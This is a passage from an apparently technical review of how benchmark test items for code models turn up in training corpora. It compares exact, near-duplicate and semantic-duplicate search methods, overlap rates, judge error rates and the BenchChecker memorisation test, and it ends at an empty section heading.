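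Using the higher of the two scores helps because the two measures miss different copies. One MBPP solution finds the smallest number of squares that add up to a given number. StarCoderData contains almost the same function with its body commented out, which scored 91 on edit similarity and 0 on trees, since a parser ignores comments. Another solution tests whether all the items in a list are different. Its match used different names and returned 1.0 and 0.0 instead of true and false, and scored 79 on edit similarity but 93 on trees. However, the tree comparison can only catch copies that reach the top 500. A copy with long new names and a different layout might be missed in the first stage, especially if the solution is short and resembles much other code.

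Riddell and colleagues searched inside files because comparing whole files misses a function pasted into other code, as with the copies of `average`. Even if a file contains a perfect copy of the test function, nine other functions of similar length would reduce the Jaccard similarity to about 0.1. An auditor could instead extract every function and compare each one with the test function. This would take much less computation than a sliding window, but it would miss the commented-out copy.

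The search found the following overlaps:

| Scores that count as a match | MBPP in StarCoderData | HumanEval in StarCoderData | MBPP in the Pile | HumanEval in the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.8% | 18.9% | 3.6% | 12.2% |
| Above 90 | 32.2% | 39.6% | 6.9% | 15.9% |
| Above 80 | 50.8% | 63.4% | 11.4% | 29.9% |

The matches in StarCoderData remained even though corpus builders had already searched The Stack for text from both benchmarks and removed what they found. The results also depend on which corpus the auditor searches. StarCoderData had perfect matches for 104 MBPP problems and the Pile for 18, but only two problems had matches in both, so the two searches together found 120. The overlap was larger for HumanEval, with 31 problems matched in StarCoderData, 20 in the Pile and 16 in both.

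### A search of whole files

*LessLeak-Bench* (Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues, 2025) searched StarCoder's training data for 83 benchmarks and found much less. The benchmarks covered tasks such as writing, repairing and reviewing code, and had about 109,000 items in total. The study compared these with 46 million training files in the same languages, a total of 1.7 trillion pairs. It used MinHash to pick out pairs with a Jaccard similarity above 0.7 on runs of two tokens, settings chosen after small trials.

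A team of eight then checked the selected pairs by hand. Two people independently labelled each pair as unrelated, related but not duplicates, semantically equivalent, or exact copies, and a third settled any disagreement. The labellers rarely disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1) of 0.94. The team confirmed 1,950 of the 6,691 pairs (29%) as duplicates.

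| Language | Benchmarks | Items with a confirmed copy | Average overlap per benchmark | Overlap across all items | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 36 | 606 | 4.8% | 1.3% | QuixBugs, 100% |
| Java | 27 | 816 | 2.8% | 1.9% | BigCloneBench, 55.7% |
| C and C++ | 20 | 108 | 0.7% | 0.5% | CodeEditorBench (one part), 8.3% |

Zhou and colleagues call the overlap minimal in general. Their averages give every benchmark the same weight, so QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs with bugs, accounts for more than half of the Python average. The result for APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems, also seems to contain an error. They report an overlap of 10.8%, but they found copies of 108 problems, which is 1.1%. With this correction, the Python average falls to 4.5%.

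A few repositories supplied many of the copies. One user's copy of Elasticsearch, a search engine written in Java, accounted for 509 confirmed pairs, nearly all involving BigCloneBench, a benchmark for tools that detect clones. Zhou and colleagues suspect that Elasticsearch was among the 25,000 Java projects that benchmark came from, but the link to the original collection had expired. A repository about clone detection in logging code supplied another 229 pairs, and a copy of QuixBugs supplied 92. Eight of the 20 repositories with the most pairs had some form of "LeetCode" in their names. LeetCode is a website of programming puzzles, and several benchmarks take problems from such sites. Zhou and colleagues attribute SWE-bench's 8.7% overlap to GitHub issues, which are in both the benchmark and the training data.

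Zhou and colleagues confirmed copies of three HumanEval problems (1.8%) and four MBPP problems (0.4%), while Riddell and colleagues had found perfect matches for 18.9% and 20.8%. Part of the gap must come from false matches in the earlier search, whose results were not systematically checked by hand. But Zhou and colleagues compared test items with whole files, so they could find a copied function only where it made up most of a file. This may also be why LeetCode repositories stand out, since people who publish puzzle solutions often keep each one in its own file.

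The result for Concode supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues found no copies of its 2,000 test items among 20 million Java files, even though Concode has a high duplication rate. It is more likely that the search missed copies inside larger files than that there were none. Their rates for benchmarks of single functions are therefore lower bounds, and the true rates may be much higher.

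On APPS, Zhou and colleagues found that StarCoder-7B had a pass@1 of 4.4% on problems with a copy in its training data and 0.9% on the rest. Riddell and colleagues likewise found higher accuracy on problems with similar training code. However, the test had at most 108 copied APPS problems, so 4.4% represents fewer than five solved problems. LeetCode puzzles may also be easier than the average APPS problem, since some APPS problems come from programming competitions.

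### False matches

A perfect score does not guarantee that two functions do the same thing. In one example from Riddell and colleagues, the first function below is the MBPP solution and the second is its match in the training data:

```python
def pos_count(list):
    pos_count = 0
    for num in list:
        if num >= 0:
            pos_count += 1
    return pos_count

def num_sym_points(sv):
    count = 0
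    for v in sv:
        if v <= 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

The first counts the numbers that are zero or more, and the second counts those that are zero or less. Dolos scored the pair 100 because the functions have the same structure apart from names and the direction of the comparison.

Other matches are genuine but mean little. One MBPP problem asks for the closest number smaller than *n*, and its solution returns `N - 1`. The search found at least ten perfect matches, as expected for such a simple function, but a StarCoder model still got the problem wrong. Code like this appears in many programs for unrelated reasons, so training on it does not necessarily help a model connect it with the task.

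Matching short runs of tokens produces even more accidental hits. *CIDR* (Savenkov, 2026) describes a large collection of code from private companies. Before using part of it to train a model, Savenkov searched 404,720 files and removed the 907 that shared at least 13 consecutive tokens with a benchmark solution. Of these, 380 matched a single PHP task whose solution contained a common way of splitting a list. The companies had developed this code privately, and Savenkov concludes that most of the matches were generic idioms rather than copies of benchmark solutions.

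Removing the files anyway was reasonable, since they made up only 0.22% of the total. False matches matter more to an auditor because they make the benchmark look more contaminated than it is. Counting test items instead of files reduces this error, since the PHP idiom accounts for 42% of the removed files but only one test item.

Very short texts can produce coincidental matches. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) reports an audit of training data for 1C:Enterprise, a platform for business software. A rule based on 13-word runs flagged 22.8% of one part of the benchmark, although none of the code in that part had an exact copy in the training data. Many of the matches came from boilerplate, and others from questions such as "Copy an array". When a text has fewer than 13 words, the rule compares the whole text, so any short title that two people happened to use counts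 as a match.

### Missed copies

Searches also miss copies, mainly because the copies have been rewritten. *ReMaRL* (2026) gives an example from KodCode, a collection of programming problems for training models. One KodCode problem asks for the same function as a HumanEval problem, with the same name, inputs and even example, but has a different solution. A search for the HumanEval solution could easily miss this semantic duplicate, though a search for the problem statement would probably find it.

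Riddell and colleagues searched only for solutions. They argue that a model benefits mainly from training on the code it has to produce, and that the test prompt often supplies the function's name anyway. This priority is sensible, but most problems have several correct solutions, and the search looked for only one. They therefore describe their overlap rates as minimums, although false matches raise those rates. Finding rewritten solutions requires comparing the meaning of code, for instance with embeddings.

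Copies can also exist in data that nobody searched. To save computing time, Riddell and colleagues left out code in other languages and everything in the Pile outside its GitHub part. They also studied only models that had not been through later stages of training, such as instruction fine-tuning. The datasets for these stages are much smaller, but as the KodCode example shows, they can contain test problems too.

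### SolBench's overlap with The Stack

Chen and colleagues compared SolBench with the Solidity files in The Stack, which they describe as the largest public code corpus containing Solidity. They found code with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.9 for 25.49% of SolBench's functions, or about 7,350. They conclude that SolBench has limited overlap with public training data. Zhou and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for models whose training data is secret, but warn that it cannot rule out contamination.

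SolBench's 25% overlap may not be small, since Riddell and colleagues considered overlaps of around 20% high. The two figures come from different matching rules, so they are not directly comparable, but there are good reasons to think SolBench's true overlap is higher than 25%.

A threshold of 0.9 allows few edits. If a function has 40 distinct tokens, a copy with two renamed variables has a similarity of 38/42, or 0.905, and passes. With three renamed variables, the similarity drops to 37/43, or 0.86, and the copy fails. A copy of a function as short as `add` fails with a single new name. These figures assume that Chen and colleagues compared single tokens. If they compared longer runs, fewer edited copies would have passed, and if they included comments, a copy with a rewritten comment could also have failed.

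Lowering the threshold would add some functions that are not copies. Even a threshold of 0.9 admits a few, since changing one operator barely lowers the similarity of a longer function. When Riddell and colleagues accepted scores above 80 instead of only 100, the overlap with StarCoderData rose by a factor of 2.4 for MBPP and 3.4 for HumanEval. The same factors may not apply to Solidity, but a single figure at 0.9 doesn't show how many functions lie just below it.

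The contents of The Stack also limit what a search can show. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the first version contains only GitHub code whose licences allow redistribution. Version 2 draws mainly on Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, and is about four times as large. *UltraData-Code* describes version 3 as a further step towards larger archives. An overlap measured on one version doesn't apply to the others, let alone to the private collections of companies that train commercial models. On MBPP, for example, the results from StarCoderData and the Pile agree only slightly.

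For SolBench, the biggest gap is probably Etherscan, the website its contracts come from. Developers publish the source code of their Ethereum contracts there and don't have to put it on GitHub as well. Chen and colleagues found close matches in The Stack for only a quarter of the functions, even though the functions had an average of 24 copies each among the contracts that passed their check. This may be because most of the copies are on Etherscan and not in The Stack.

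A company that trains models can collect code from Etherscan too, or use an existing collection such as DISL. SolBench comes entirely from DISL, so the training data of a model trained on all of DISL would have a 100% overlap with the benchmark. The check therefore shows only that roughly a quarter of SolBench has close matches in The Stack, which is a narrower conclusion than the one Chen and colleagues draw. For models trained on other collections of Solidity code, the overlap could be anything up to 100%.

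Searching DISL would show how many near-duplicates each test function has in code that a model might have trained on, though not what a particular model did train on. The Stack is less useful for this because its builders removed near-duplicate files, and a corpus that kept them could contain many more copies.

### Choosing a threshold

No single threshold suits every benchmark. Zhou and colleagues used 0.7 throughout, but the share of matches that they confirmed by hand varied enormously:

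| Benchmark | Pairs above the threshold | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | 84 | 84 |
| APPS | 240 | 193 |
| BugsInPy | 322 | 56 |
| SWE-bench | 2,175 | 221 |
| CodeReview, Java part | 1,330 | 0 |

Without the manual check, the Java part of CodeReview, a benchmark for reviewing code changes, would have seemed to have a serious problem. An auditor therefore has to label some of the benchmark's own matches by hand to find false positives, and preferably some pairs below the threshold to find missed copies.

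SolBench can serve as an example, with invented labels. Suppose an auditor finds the closest match for every function, then takes a random sample of 200 from the 7,350 functions at or above 0.9 and another 200 from the remaining 21,475. Two people compare each sampled function with its match. They confirm 180 copies in the first group and 20 in the second. The estimated number of functions with a copy is then

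7,350 × 180/200 + 21,475 × 20/200 ≈ 8,760,

which is 30% of the benchmark. Allowing for sampling error, the 95% range is about 27% to 34%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group below 0.9, because it is nearly three times as large, so further labelling should concentrate there. Splitting that group into bands, such as 0.7 to 0.9 and below 0.7, would help as well.

Chopra also checked for false matches by searching code too old to contain a copy, which takes little extra work. Chopra treated a version of a file as still containing a SWE-bench repair if it had at least 90% of the repair's substantial new lines. The same search of versions from before the repair should have found nothing, but it found a match in 9.1% of cases for repairs with only one or two such lines, and in 2.8% for longer repairs. This difference suggests labelling short and long functions separately. The check is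 harder to apply to functions that programmers have been copying for years, because the auditor may not know when the original first appeared.

The auditor can then report the overlap for exact duplicates and at one or two looser thresholds, along with the estimate from the labelled samples and its range. Each figure should come with the name and version of the corpus, since the sampling error covers only the code the auditor searched.

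## Finding rewritten copies that text matching misses

A training corpus can contain a test task without containing its text. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning `[1, [2, 3]]` into `[1, 2, 3]`. Its reference solution keeps a stack of items still to process, roughly like this:

```python
def flatten_list(items):
    stack, result = [items], []
    while stack:
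        item = stack.pop()
        if isinstance(item, list):
            stack.extend(item)
        else:
            result.append(item)
    return result[::-1]
```

The public training data of OLMo-3 includes a function that does the same job by calling itself on each inner list:

```python
def flatten(nested):
    flat = []
    for element in nested:
        if isinstance(element, list):
            flat.extend(flatten(element))
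        else:
            flat.append(element)
    return flat
```

If a rewritten copy of a function shares only short runs of tokens with the original, a search for shared runs of 13 tokens won't find it. Developers still rely on such searches. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a filter that removed 88,625 documents by looking for runs of eight tokens shared with benchmark questions. The developers say it can't find a test item that someone has paraphrased or translated.

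### Embedding, retrieval and a judge

To find rewritten copies, an auditor can use an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Its developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (**u** · **v**) / (|**u**| × |**v**|).

It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and close to 0 when they have little in common. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The search then has four steps:

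1. Cut the corpus into short texts, and embed each of them along with every test item.
2. For each test item, retrieve the texts with the highest cosine similarity.
3. Give each pair to a language model, the judge, with a definition of "the same task", and ask it for a label.
4. Have people label a sample of the pairs themselves, and count how often the judge wrongly accepts or rejects a pair.

The third step is necessary because two texts can be close in meaning and still set different tasks. *What Should We Remove?* (Xin, 2026) measured this on mathematics problems from 16 open training sets. One rule removed any training problem with a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 to a benchmark problem. Of 59 sampled problems that the rule would remove, 52 were not copies of benchmark problems.

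On three training sets that Xin had set aside, a rule that sent doubtful pairs to a model judge had a precision of 98.1% (the share of flagged pairs that are real copies) and a recall of 98.2% (the share of real copies that it flags). Exact matching had a recall of only 7%, and adding token runs and Jaccard similarity raised this to 30%. All of these recall figures exclude copies that the search didn't retrieve.

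Some developers now use an LLM judge in their own filters. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a filter in which Claude Opus 4.6 judges pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.75 or a large verbatim overlap. The filter removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the post-training data. These samples matched 6% of the questions in 30 benchmarks. However, the filter only compares training prompts with benchmark questions, so it would miss a test function pasted into an answer.

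### Semantic duplicates in OLMo-3's training data

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran the largest search of this kind for code in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, where "soft" contamination means contamination by semantic duplicates. They embedded a 1% sample of OLMo-3's pretraining data and all the data from three later training stages: 2 million prompts with answers, 260,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and 169,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. This gave them about 350 million texts to compare with each test item.

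The code benchmarks were the 257 tasks in a cleaned-up MBPP test set and 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. For each item, the team retrieved the 100 most similar texts from each data set and had Gemini 3 Flash label them. A text counted as a semantic duplicate if it posed the same task, or a harder one whose solution would also solve the test item. A stronger model then checked the matches.

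The search found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP task and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Checking only the most similar text for each problem would have found duplicates for 90% of MBPP and 28% of CodeForces. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of murder mysteries that test reasoning, where the highest similarity was about 0.4.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested how many of the matched pairs standard text filters would have caught. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs. Low figures were partly to be expected, because OLMo-3's developers had already filtered their data for 13-token matches, which should have removed the easiest copies. Even so, the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark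 on which the developers report a score.

To measure the judge's errors, the team labelled about 20 pairs of each kind by hand and ran the judge ten times on each. The table shows how often it gave a label that counts as a duplicate:

| Label given by people | MBPP | CodeForces |
|---|---|---|
| Same task in other words | 96.5% | 100% |
| Training task is harder and covers the test task | 83.5% | 69.6% |
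| Training task covers only part of the test task | 5.5% | 4.3% |
| Unrelated | 4.5% | 0% |

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the judge's errors make their estimates too low, since it misses real duplicates more often than it accepts false ones. That is reasonable for CodeForces, but not for the figure of 100% on MBPP. A task counts as duplicated if even one of its candidates passes. If the judge accepted 4.5% of unrelated texts at random, a task with 100 unrelated candidates and no real duplicate would still have a

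1 − 0.955^100 ≈ 99%

chance of at least one false match. The real risk is lower, because the second model removed some errors and because the mistakes may come from one or two confusing pairs. The result for the single most similar text is better evidence, since an error rate of 4.5% can't explain 90%. It is therefore safe to say that most MBPP tasks have a duplicate by this definition, but less safe to say that all of them do.

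### How similar the duplicates are

The definition is broad enough to include different problems solved by the same algorithm. The team had a model sort 2,350 of the pairs by type. Only about 30% of the MBPP pairs and 27% of the CodeForces pairs stated the same problem in nearly the same words, a paraphrase or another language. In 43% of the MBPP pairs and 63% of the CodeForces pairs, the problems were different but the same algorithm solved both.

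One MBPP task, for example, is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The task it was matched with is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. The first problem becomes the second if every 0 counts as +1 and every 1 as −1, but noticing this is a large part of solving the first.

A duplicated task can also come with a wrong solution. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Bob tries to keep Alice's total low. The training data contains a shortened problem statement, followed by code in which Bob picks the move that is best for Alice.

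A single rate of semantic duplicates therefore combines quite different cases. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *TRACER*, separate them into four categories:

| Category | Test task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical: one solution works for both | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array |
| Nearly identical: the same problem with small changes | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position |
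| Shared logic: different goals but the same core algorithm | Return the longest string, settling ties alphabetically | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a graph |

The boundaries are not sharp. The third pair could easily count as a small change to the same problem.

Their tool, TRACER, first has a language model rewrite all task descriptions in one concise style. It embeds the rewritten descriptions and sorts pairs of them by similarity. Pairs at 0.9 or above count as functionally identical, and pairs at 0.6 or below count as unrelated. A language model assigns the pairs in between to one of the four categories. TRACER then drops pairs in which either task is trivial.

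To test TRACER, Di and colleagues hand-labelled 540 pairs from three benchmarks and three fine-tuning datasets. With GPT-5 as the judge, TRACER had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.91, averaged over the four categories. The score fell to 0.72 without the rewriting step, and to 0.37 with similarity thresholds instead of a judge. However, using the thresholds to choose which pairs GPT-5 judges cut the cost from about $1,636 to $129.

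When the task was only to separate related pairs from unrelated ones, TRACER scored 0.92. A version of the two-stage search by Riddell and colleagues scored 0.65, and LLM Decontaminator, an older tool that uses a model as a judge, scored 0.29. The comparison favours TRACER because shared logic counts as contamination, and the older tools were designed to find closer copies. LLM Decontaminator made no false matches but found only 17% of the related pairs. Functionally identical pairs make up 11% of the related pairs, so a tool that looked only for restatements of the same task would get a similar result.

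All the labelled pairs had an embedding similarity above 0.5, so the test can't show how many duplicates fall below that. TRACER also compares only task descriptions, not code.

### Fine-tuning on duplicates

Whether semantic duplicates matter for a score depends on what a model gains from them. To test this, Spiesberger and colleagues split MBPP into two halves and fine-tuned OLMo-3's 7-billion-parameter instruction model, training it further on a small set of duplicates of one half for ten passes. They then tested it on both halves.

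To make the semantic duplicates, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote five paraphrases of each task and five different solutions, and the team checked the solutions against the task's tests. Another version of OLMo-3 was trained on items from the model's own data that had high cosine similarity to MBPP but were not chosen as duplicates. HumanEval, the other set of Python exercises, served as a control.

| Training data | MBPP, seen half | MBPP, unseen half | HumanEval |
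|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 46.4% (both halves) | | 55.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Merely similar items | 48.8% (both halves) | | 53.1% |

Exact duplicates raised the score by 16.6 points on the tasks the model had trained on, but by only 2.4 points on the others. Semantic duplicates raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. Items that were only similar made little difference.

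Each MBPP score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the gain of 7.2 on the unseen half could be due to chance. The halves may also not be equally hard, since the original model's scores on them differed by 6 points. The large gain from exact duplicates on the seen half is much clearer.

The strongest results come from MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, not code. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 66% on MuSR. After training on exact or semantic duplicates of one half of the benchmark, it scored 85% to 88% on both halves, but its score on a similar benchmark of detective stories barely changed. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates hardly helped, and one set of heavily rewritten puzzles lowered the score.

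Another experiment with MuSR used a smaller amount of contamination, which the team considers realistic. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. According to the web version of the paper, *soft contamination*, after ten passes OLMo-3 scored 16.9 points higher on the seen half than a model trained on clean data, and 11.4 points higher on the unseen half. Two Qwen models showed similar gains, but after five passes OLMo-3 had no significant gain on either half.

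The dose is also doubtful. It assumes that 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given test item, a rate taken from MBPP. At that rate, the 350 million texts searched would include 140,000 duplicates of each MBPP task, but the paper's appendix gives a range from tens to about a hundred.

### Duplicates and ordinary learning

Flattening a list is a standard exercise found in textbooks, tutorials and many programs, and programmers often write it without copying anyone. A student who learned it from a book and then solved it in an exam would not have cheated. If nearly every MBPP task has a duplicate in this sense, the search may only have shown that MBPP consists of common tasks and that OLMo-3 learned to program from ordinary material.

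Di and colleagues accept part of this objection, which is why TRACER drops trivial tasks. A task is trivial if it is a single basic operation, returns a single value and corresponds to a built-in function. This step removed 18.6% of the pairs that TRACER had flagged, and without it the F1 score fell from 0.91 to 0.74. The step would also remove finding the largest number in a list, which Di and colleagues use as an example of functionally identical tasks. But flattening a list would probably stay, because it returns a list and Python has no built-in function for it.

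Spiesberger and colleagues also accept that duplicates can arise independently, but argue that a duplicate's origin doesn't matter if the score is supposed to show how well a model handles unfamiliar tasks. They use the unseen half and the control benchmark to find out what the model gained from the duplicates. A model that had only memorized answers would not improve on the unseen half, while one that had become better at programming or reasoning in general should also improve on the control. A gain on the unseen half but not on the control means that the model got better at one benchmark's kind of task, which they call shallow generalization.

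MuSR fits this description well, but the code results don't. After training on semantic duplicates of MBPP tasks, the model gained 11.7 points on HumanEval, more than on either half of MBPP, as one would expect if it had simply learned to write better Python. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that their duplicates required some generalization because they were varied and of high quality. This is plausible, since Opus had written several solutions to each task and commented nearly every line. But it also means that the experiment can't separate the effect of duplicates from that of good training data. Doing so would have required a model trained on equally good solutions to unrelated tasks.

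Merely similar items had no detectable effect, which is some evidence that general practice with related code is not enough, but those items may also have been less varied or less carefully written. The objection therefore still applies to semantic duplicates in code.

This objection is weaker for exact duplicates. In the MBPP experiment, nearly all of the gain from exact duplicates was on tasks the model had trained on, and its HumanEval score fell. The model seems to have memorized particular items rather than become better at programming. Exact duplicates are also more relevant to a benchmark such as SolBench, whose functions have many identical copies in public contracts. Programmers rarely write the same 80 tokens and the same comment independently. However, ten passes over a few hundred tasks is much heavier exposure than scattered copies in a corpus of trillions of tokens, so the size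 of the gain doesn't carry over to models trained on such a corpus.

None of these searches covered functions mined from repositories, which would require some changes to the method. An MBPP task describes everything the function has to do, but a mined function often depends on the code around it. For example, the comment "Returns the balance of an account" fits thousands of Solidity functions, but the correct body depends on what each contract calls its list of balances. The judge should therefore compare the code and its context as well as the comment. Searching by description alone would also miss the many copies that have no comment. Spiesberger and colleagues embedded MBPP's descriptions and solutions separately when they searched the pretraining data, and the same approach would work for mined functions.

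To check how much of the result is due to common tasks, an auditor could also write new functions of the same kinds, such as arithmetic helpers and getters, and run the same search on them. If the new functions had matches nearly as often as the benchmark's, the benchmark's match rate would mostly reflect how common such tasks are. Separate rates for identical tasks, small variations and shared algorithms would make the comparison more informative.

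## Checking for exposure when the training data is secret

Most companies that sell access to language models don't disclose their training data, so auditors can't search it for the test code. The usual safeguard is to test a model only on code published after its training cutoff, the date its developers stopped adding training data. This works for code written from scratch after that date, but a new repository can consist largely of functions copied from older code.

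*Beyond Dependencies* (2024) surveyed nearly 108 million open-source projects, excluding forks, and found that 80% contained at least one file copied from another project. The survey counted only identical files, so it missed functions pasted into new files.

Removing copies from a benchmark can also hide a function's age. Suppose a function occurs in two contracts, each with a 10% chance of being newer than the cutoff date, and the benchmark builder keeps one copy at random. If the kept copy is newer than the cutoff, the other still has a 90% chance of being older than it. With *c* copies, the share of apparently new functions that have no copy from before the cutoff is 0.1^(*c* − 1), or 10% for two copies and 1% for three. Real copies cluster in time, so the true share would be higher. But the functions that passed SolBench's check had 24 copies on average, so the date of one copy is a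 poor guide to such a function's age.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in RepoBench, a code-completion benchmark. The study tested 580 repositories created between October 6 and December 31, 2023, almost entirely after the reported cutoff dates of three models. It found strong signs of memorisation in 78 repositories for CodeLlama-34B, 82 for DeepSeekCoderV2-Lite and 68 for GPT-4o. The paper gives the share as about 15%, but these counts are 12% to 14% of the total. Up to 5% could be false alarms, the error rate the test allows for each repository.

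One repository flagged for all three models brought together several Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. The models also reproduced the expected line up to 60% more often in flagged repositories than in others. Widely reused code is easier to predict, which may explain some of that difference.

An auditor can screen new code for old copies before using it. *Uncovering Pretraining Code in LLMs* (2025) describes a set of unseen Python functions built this way. For each candidate written after the models' cutoff dates, the team searched for its name, its variable names and the full sequence of functions it calls. The final set had only 214 files. This kind of search can reject a new function that shares a common name with an old one, and it misses copies that programmers have thoroughly rewritten.

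### How BenchChecker works

Wu and colleagues designed BenchChecker for bug-repair benchmarks such as SWE-bench. It checks whether the model trained on the repository, and whether the repository contained the repair at the cutoff date. It does not compare the model's repair with the original, because a model can infer a repair from the bug report, or memorise the idea and write it differently. BenchChecker requires only the model's text output, the cutoff date and the repository's public history.

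The repository test has four steps:

1. Find patterns that occur several times in the repository, such as cloned blocks, repeated comments or words that often appear together. A model is more likely to memorise repeated text.
2. From each pattern, choose a target word that is rare in a large collection of other repositories.
3. Use a small language model to check that the code before the target gives little clue to it.
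4. Give the model under test the code before the target and draw many answers. If any of them reproduces the target exactly, count a hit.

In one example, the names `getOptions` and `enableTypeCheck` repeatedly occur together in a repository. A model trained on that repository is more likely to produce the second name after the first.

A model can also guess some targets without having trained on the repository. Let *P*₀ be the probability of such a hit. If the model scores *k* hits on *n* prompts, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is the p-value:

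p = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *P*₀^*i* × (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*.

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts out of *n*. Wu and colleagues found that a *P*₀ of about 0.08 worked best for Python and 0.2 for Java, where code is more regular and so easier to guess. Suppose a model scores 3 hits on 10 Python prompts. The probabilities of 0, 1 and 2 hits by guessing are 0.434, 0.378 and 0.148, so

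p = 1 − (0.434 + 0.378 + 0.148) = 0.04.

This p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor would conclude that the model probably trained on the repository. With Java's *P*₀, the same three hits give a p-value of 0.32, which is no evidence that it did.

The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, but code from one repository often has a common structure. Wu and colleagues remove similar prompts to reduce this problem. They also give more weight to hits on rare and unpredictable words, so the final value is better treated as a score than an exact probability.

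The restrictions on the prompts are essential. In a test with StarCoder on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks, the full method found every repository in the training data with no false positives. Without the requirement for repeated patterns, it found only 43% of them. The false positive rate rose to 49% when common target words were allowed and to 32% when predictable ones were.

BenchChecker checks for the repair without using the model under test. It takes the last version of the repository before the cutoff date, removes comments, standardises the layout and uses syntax trees to locate the code that corresponds to each part of the repair. An embedding model then compares that code with the repair. If every part has a similar counterpart, BenchChecker counts the task as contaminated. If the comparison is inconclusive, it puts the code from the pre-cutoff version into the buggy version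 and runs the benchmark's tests.

### Accuracy and reused code

Wu and colleagues compared BenchChecker with methods that use the probabilities a model assigns to code. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen contaminated item above a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The models were StarCoder, StarCoder2 and CodeGen2, which they describe as trained on version 2 of The Stack. That is true of StarCoder2, but the other two came out in May 2023, before the September 2023 snapshot behind version 2. The StarCoder2 results are therefore the most reliable. For SWE-bench Verified, they were:

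| Method | AUC for detecting the repository | AUC for detecting contaminated tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss (how improbable the model finds the code) | 0.765 | 0.465 |
| Loss relative to the code's compressed size | 0.507 | 0.494 |
| Loss relative to that of another model | 0.961 | 0.449 |
| BenchChecker | 0.999 | 0.945 |

Some of the probability methods detect repositories well, but none can identify which repairs the model trained on. One repair in the table's benchmark changes a single value from `1` to `right`, which hardly affects the average probability of the surrounding code. BenchChecker finds the repair by looking it up in the repository's history, which the other methods don't use, so the scores in the last column aren't directly comparable. The near-perfect AUC for repositories is also based on only 12 benchmark repositories, compared against 100 newer ones that Wu and colleagues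 added as negative examples.

Reused code caused 90.3% of the repository test's false positives. The newer repositories contained fragments of older projects that were in the training data. One newer repository was a business application built on template code for Spring, a Java framework, and the model correctly completed rare names from the template, such as `AuthorizationScope`. Such results are errors in a test of whether a model trained on a particular repository, but correct detections in an audit of copied functions, because the model did train on the copied code.

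The method also misses some contaminated tasks. In 87% of the cases where it failed to find a repair, the repair was in an older version of the code that had entered the training data but not in the version BenchChecker checked. Copies and forks can preserve such old versions. They accounted for about 3% of the tasks in the Python benchmarks and 10% in the Java ones.

### The effect on SWE-bench scores

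Wu and colleagues then removed the tasks that BenchChecker flagged from SWE-bench Verified and recalculated the scores. The table shows the best result for five of the models:

| Model | Released | All tasks | Remaining tasks | Relative drop | Drop with the original mix of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 42.5% | 7.4 points |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 11.2 points |
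| Claude 4 | May 2025 | 76.8% | 70.1% | 8.7% | 2.9 points |
| Doubao-Seed | May 2025 | 78.8% | 74.7% | 5.2% | 1.2 points |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 10.3% | 4.1 points |

They summarise the trend as a decline from about 40% in 2023 to 5% in 2025, and attribute it to better generalisation. However, 5% is the lowest figure for 2025, and Claude 3.7, released that February, had a drop of 14.7%. The same loss in percentage points is also a smaller relative drop when the original score is higher. GPT-4's score fell by 9.5 points and Doubao-Seed's by 4.1, a much smaller difference than the one between their relative drops of 42.5% and 5.2%.

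The remaining tasks are also harder. Repairs that would take a person one to four hours make up 8% of the full benchmark but 14% of the tasks left for Doubao-Seed. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving each of the four difficulty bands its original weight. Doubao-Seed's drop then shrinks to 1.2 points, well within the sampling error for 174 tasks. GPT-4 still loses 7.4 points, so the change in difficulty doesn't fully explain the decline between these two models.

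One explanation for the decline is better generalisation. Another is that the newer models solve most tasks anyway, which leaves less for memorised repairs to add. The repository test can't distinguish between these explanations because it flagged every source repository for every commercial model. Deciding which tasks to remove therefore depended entirely on cutoff dates and public code history.

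### Comparing a function with renamed versions

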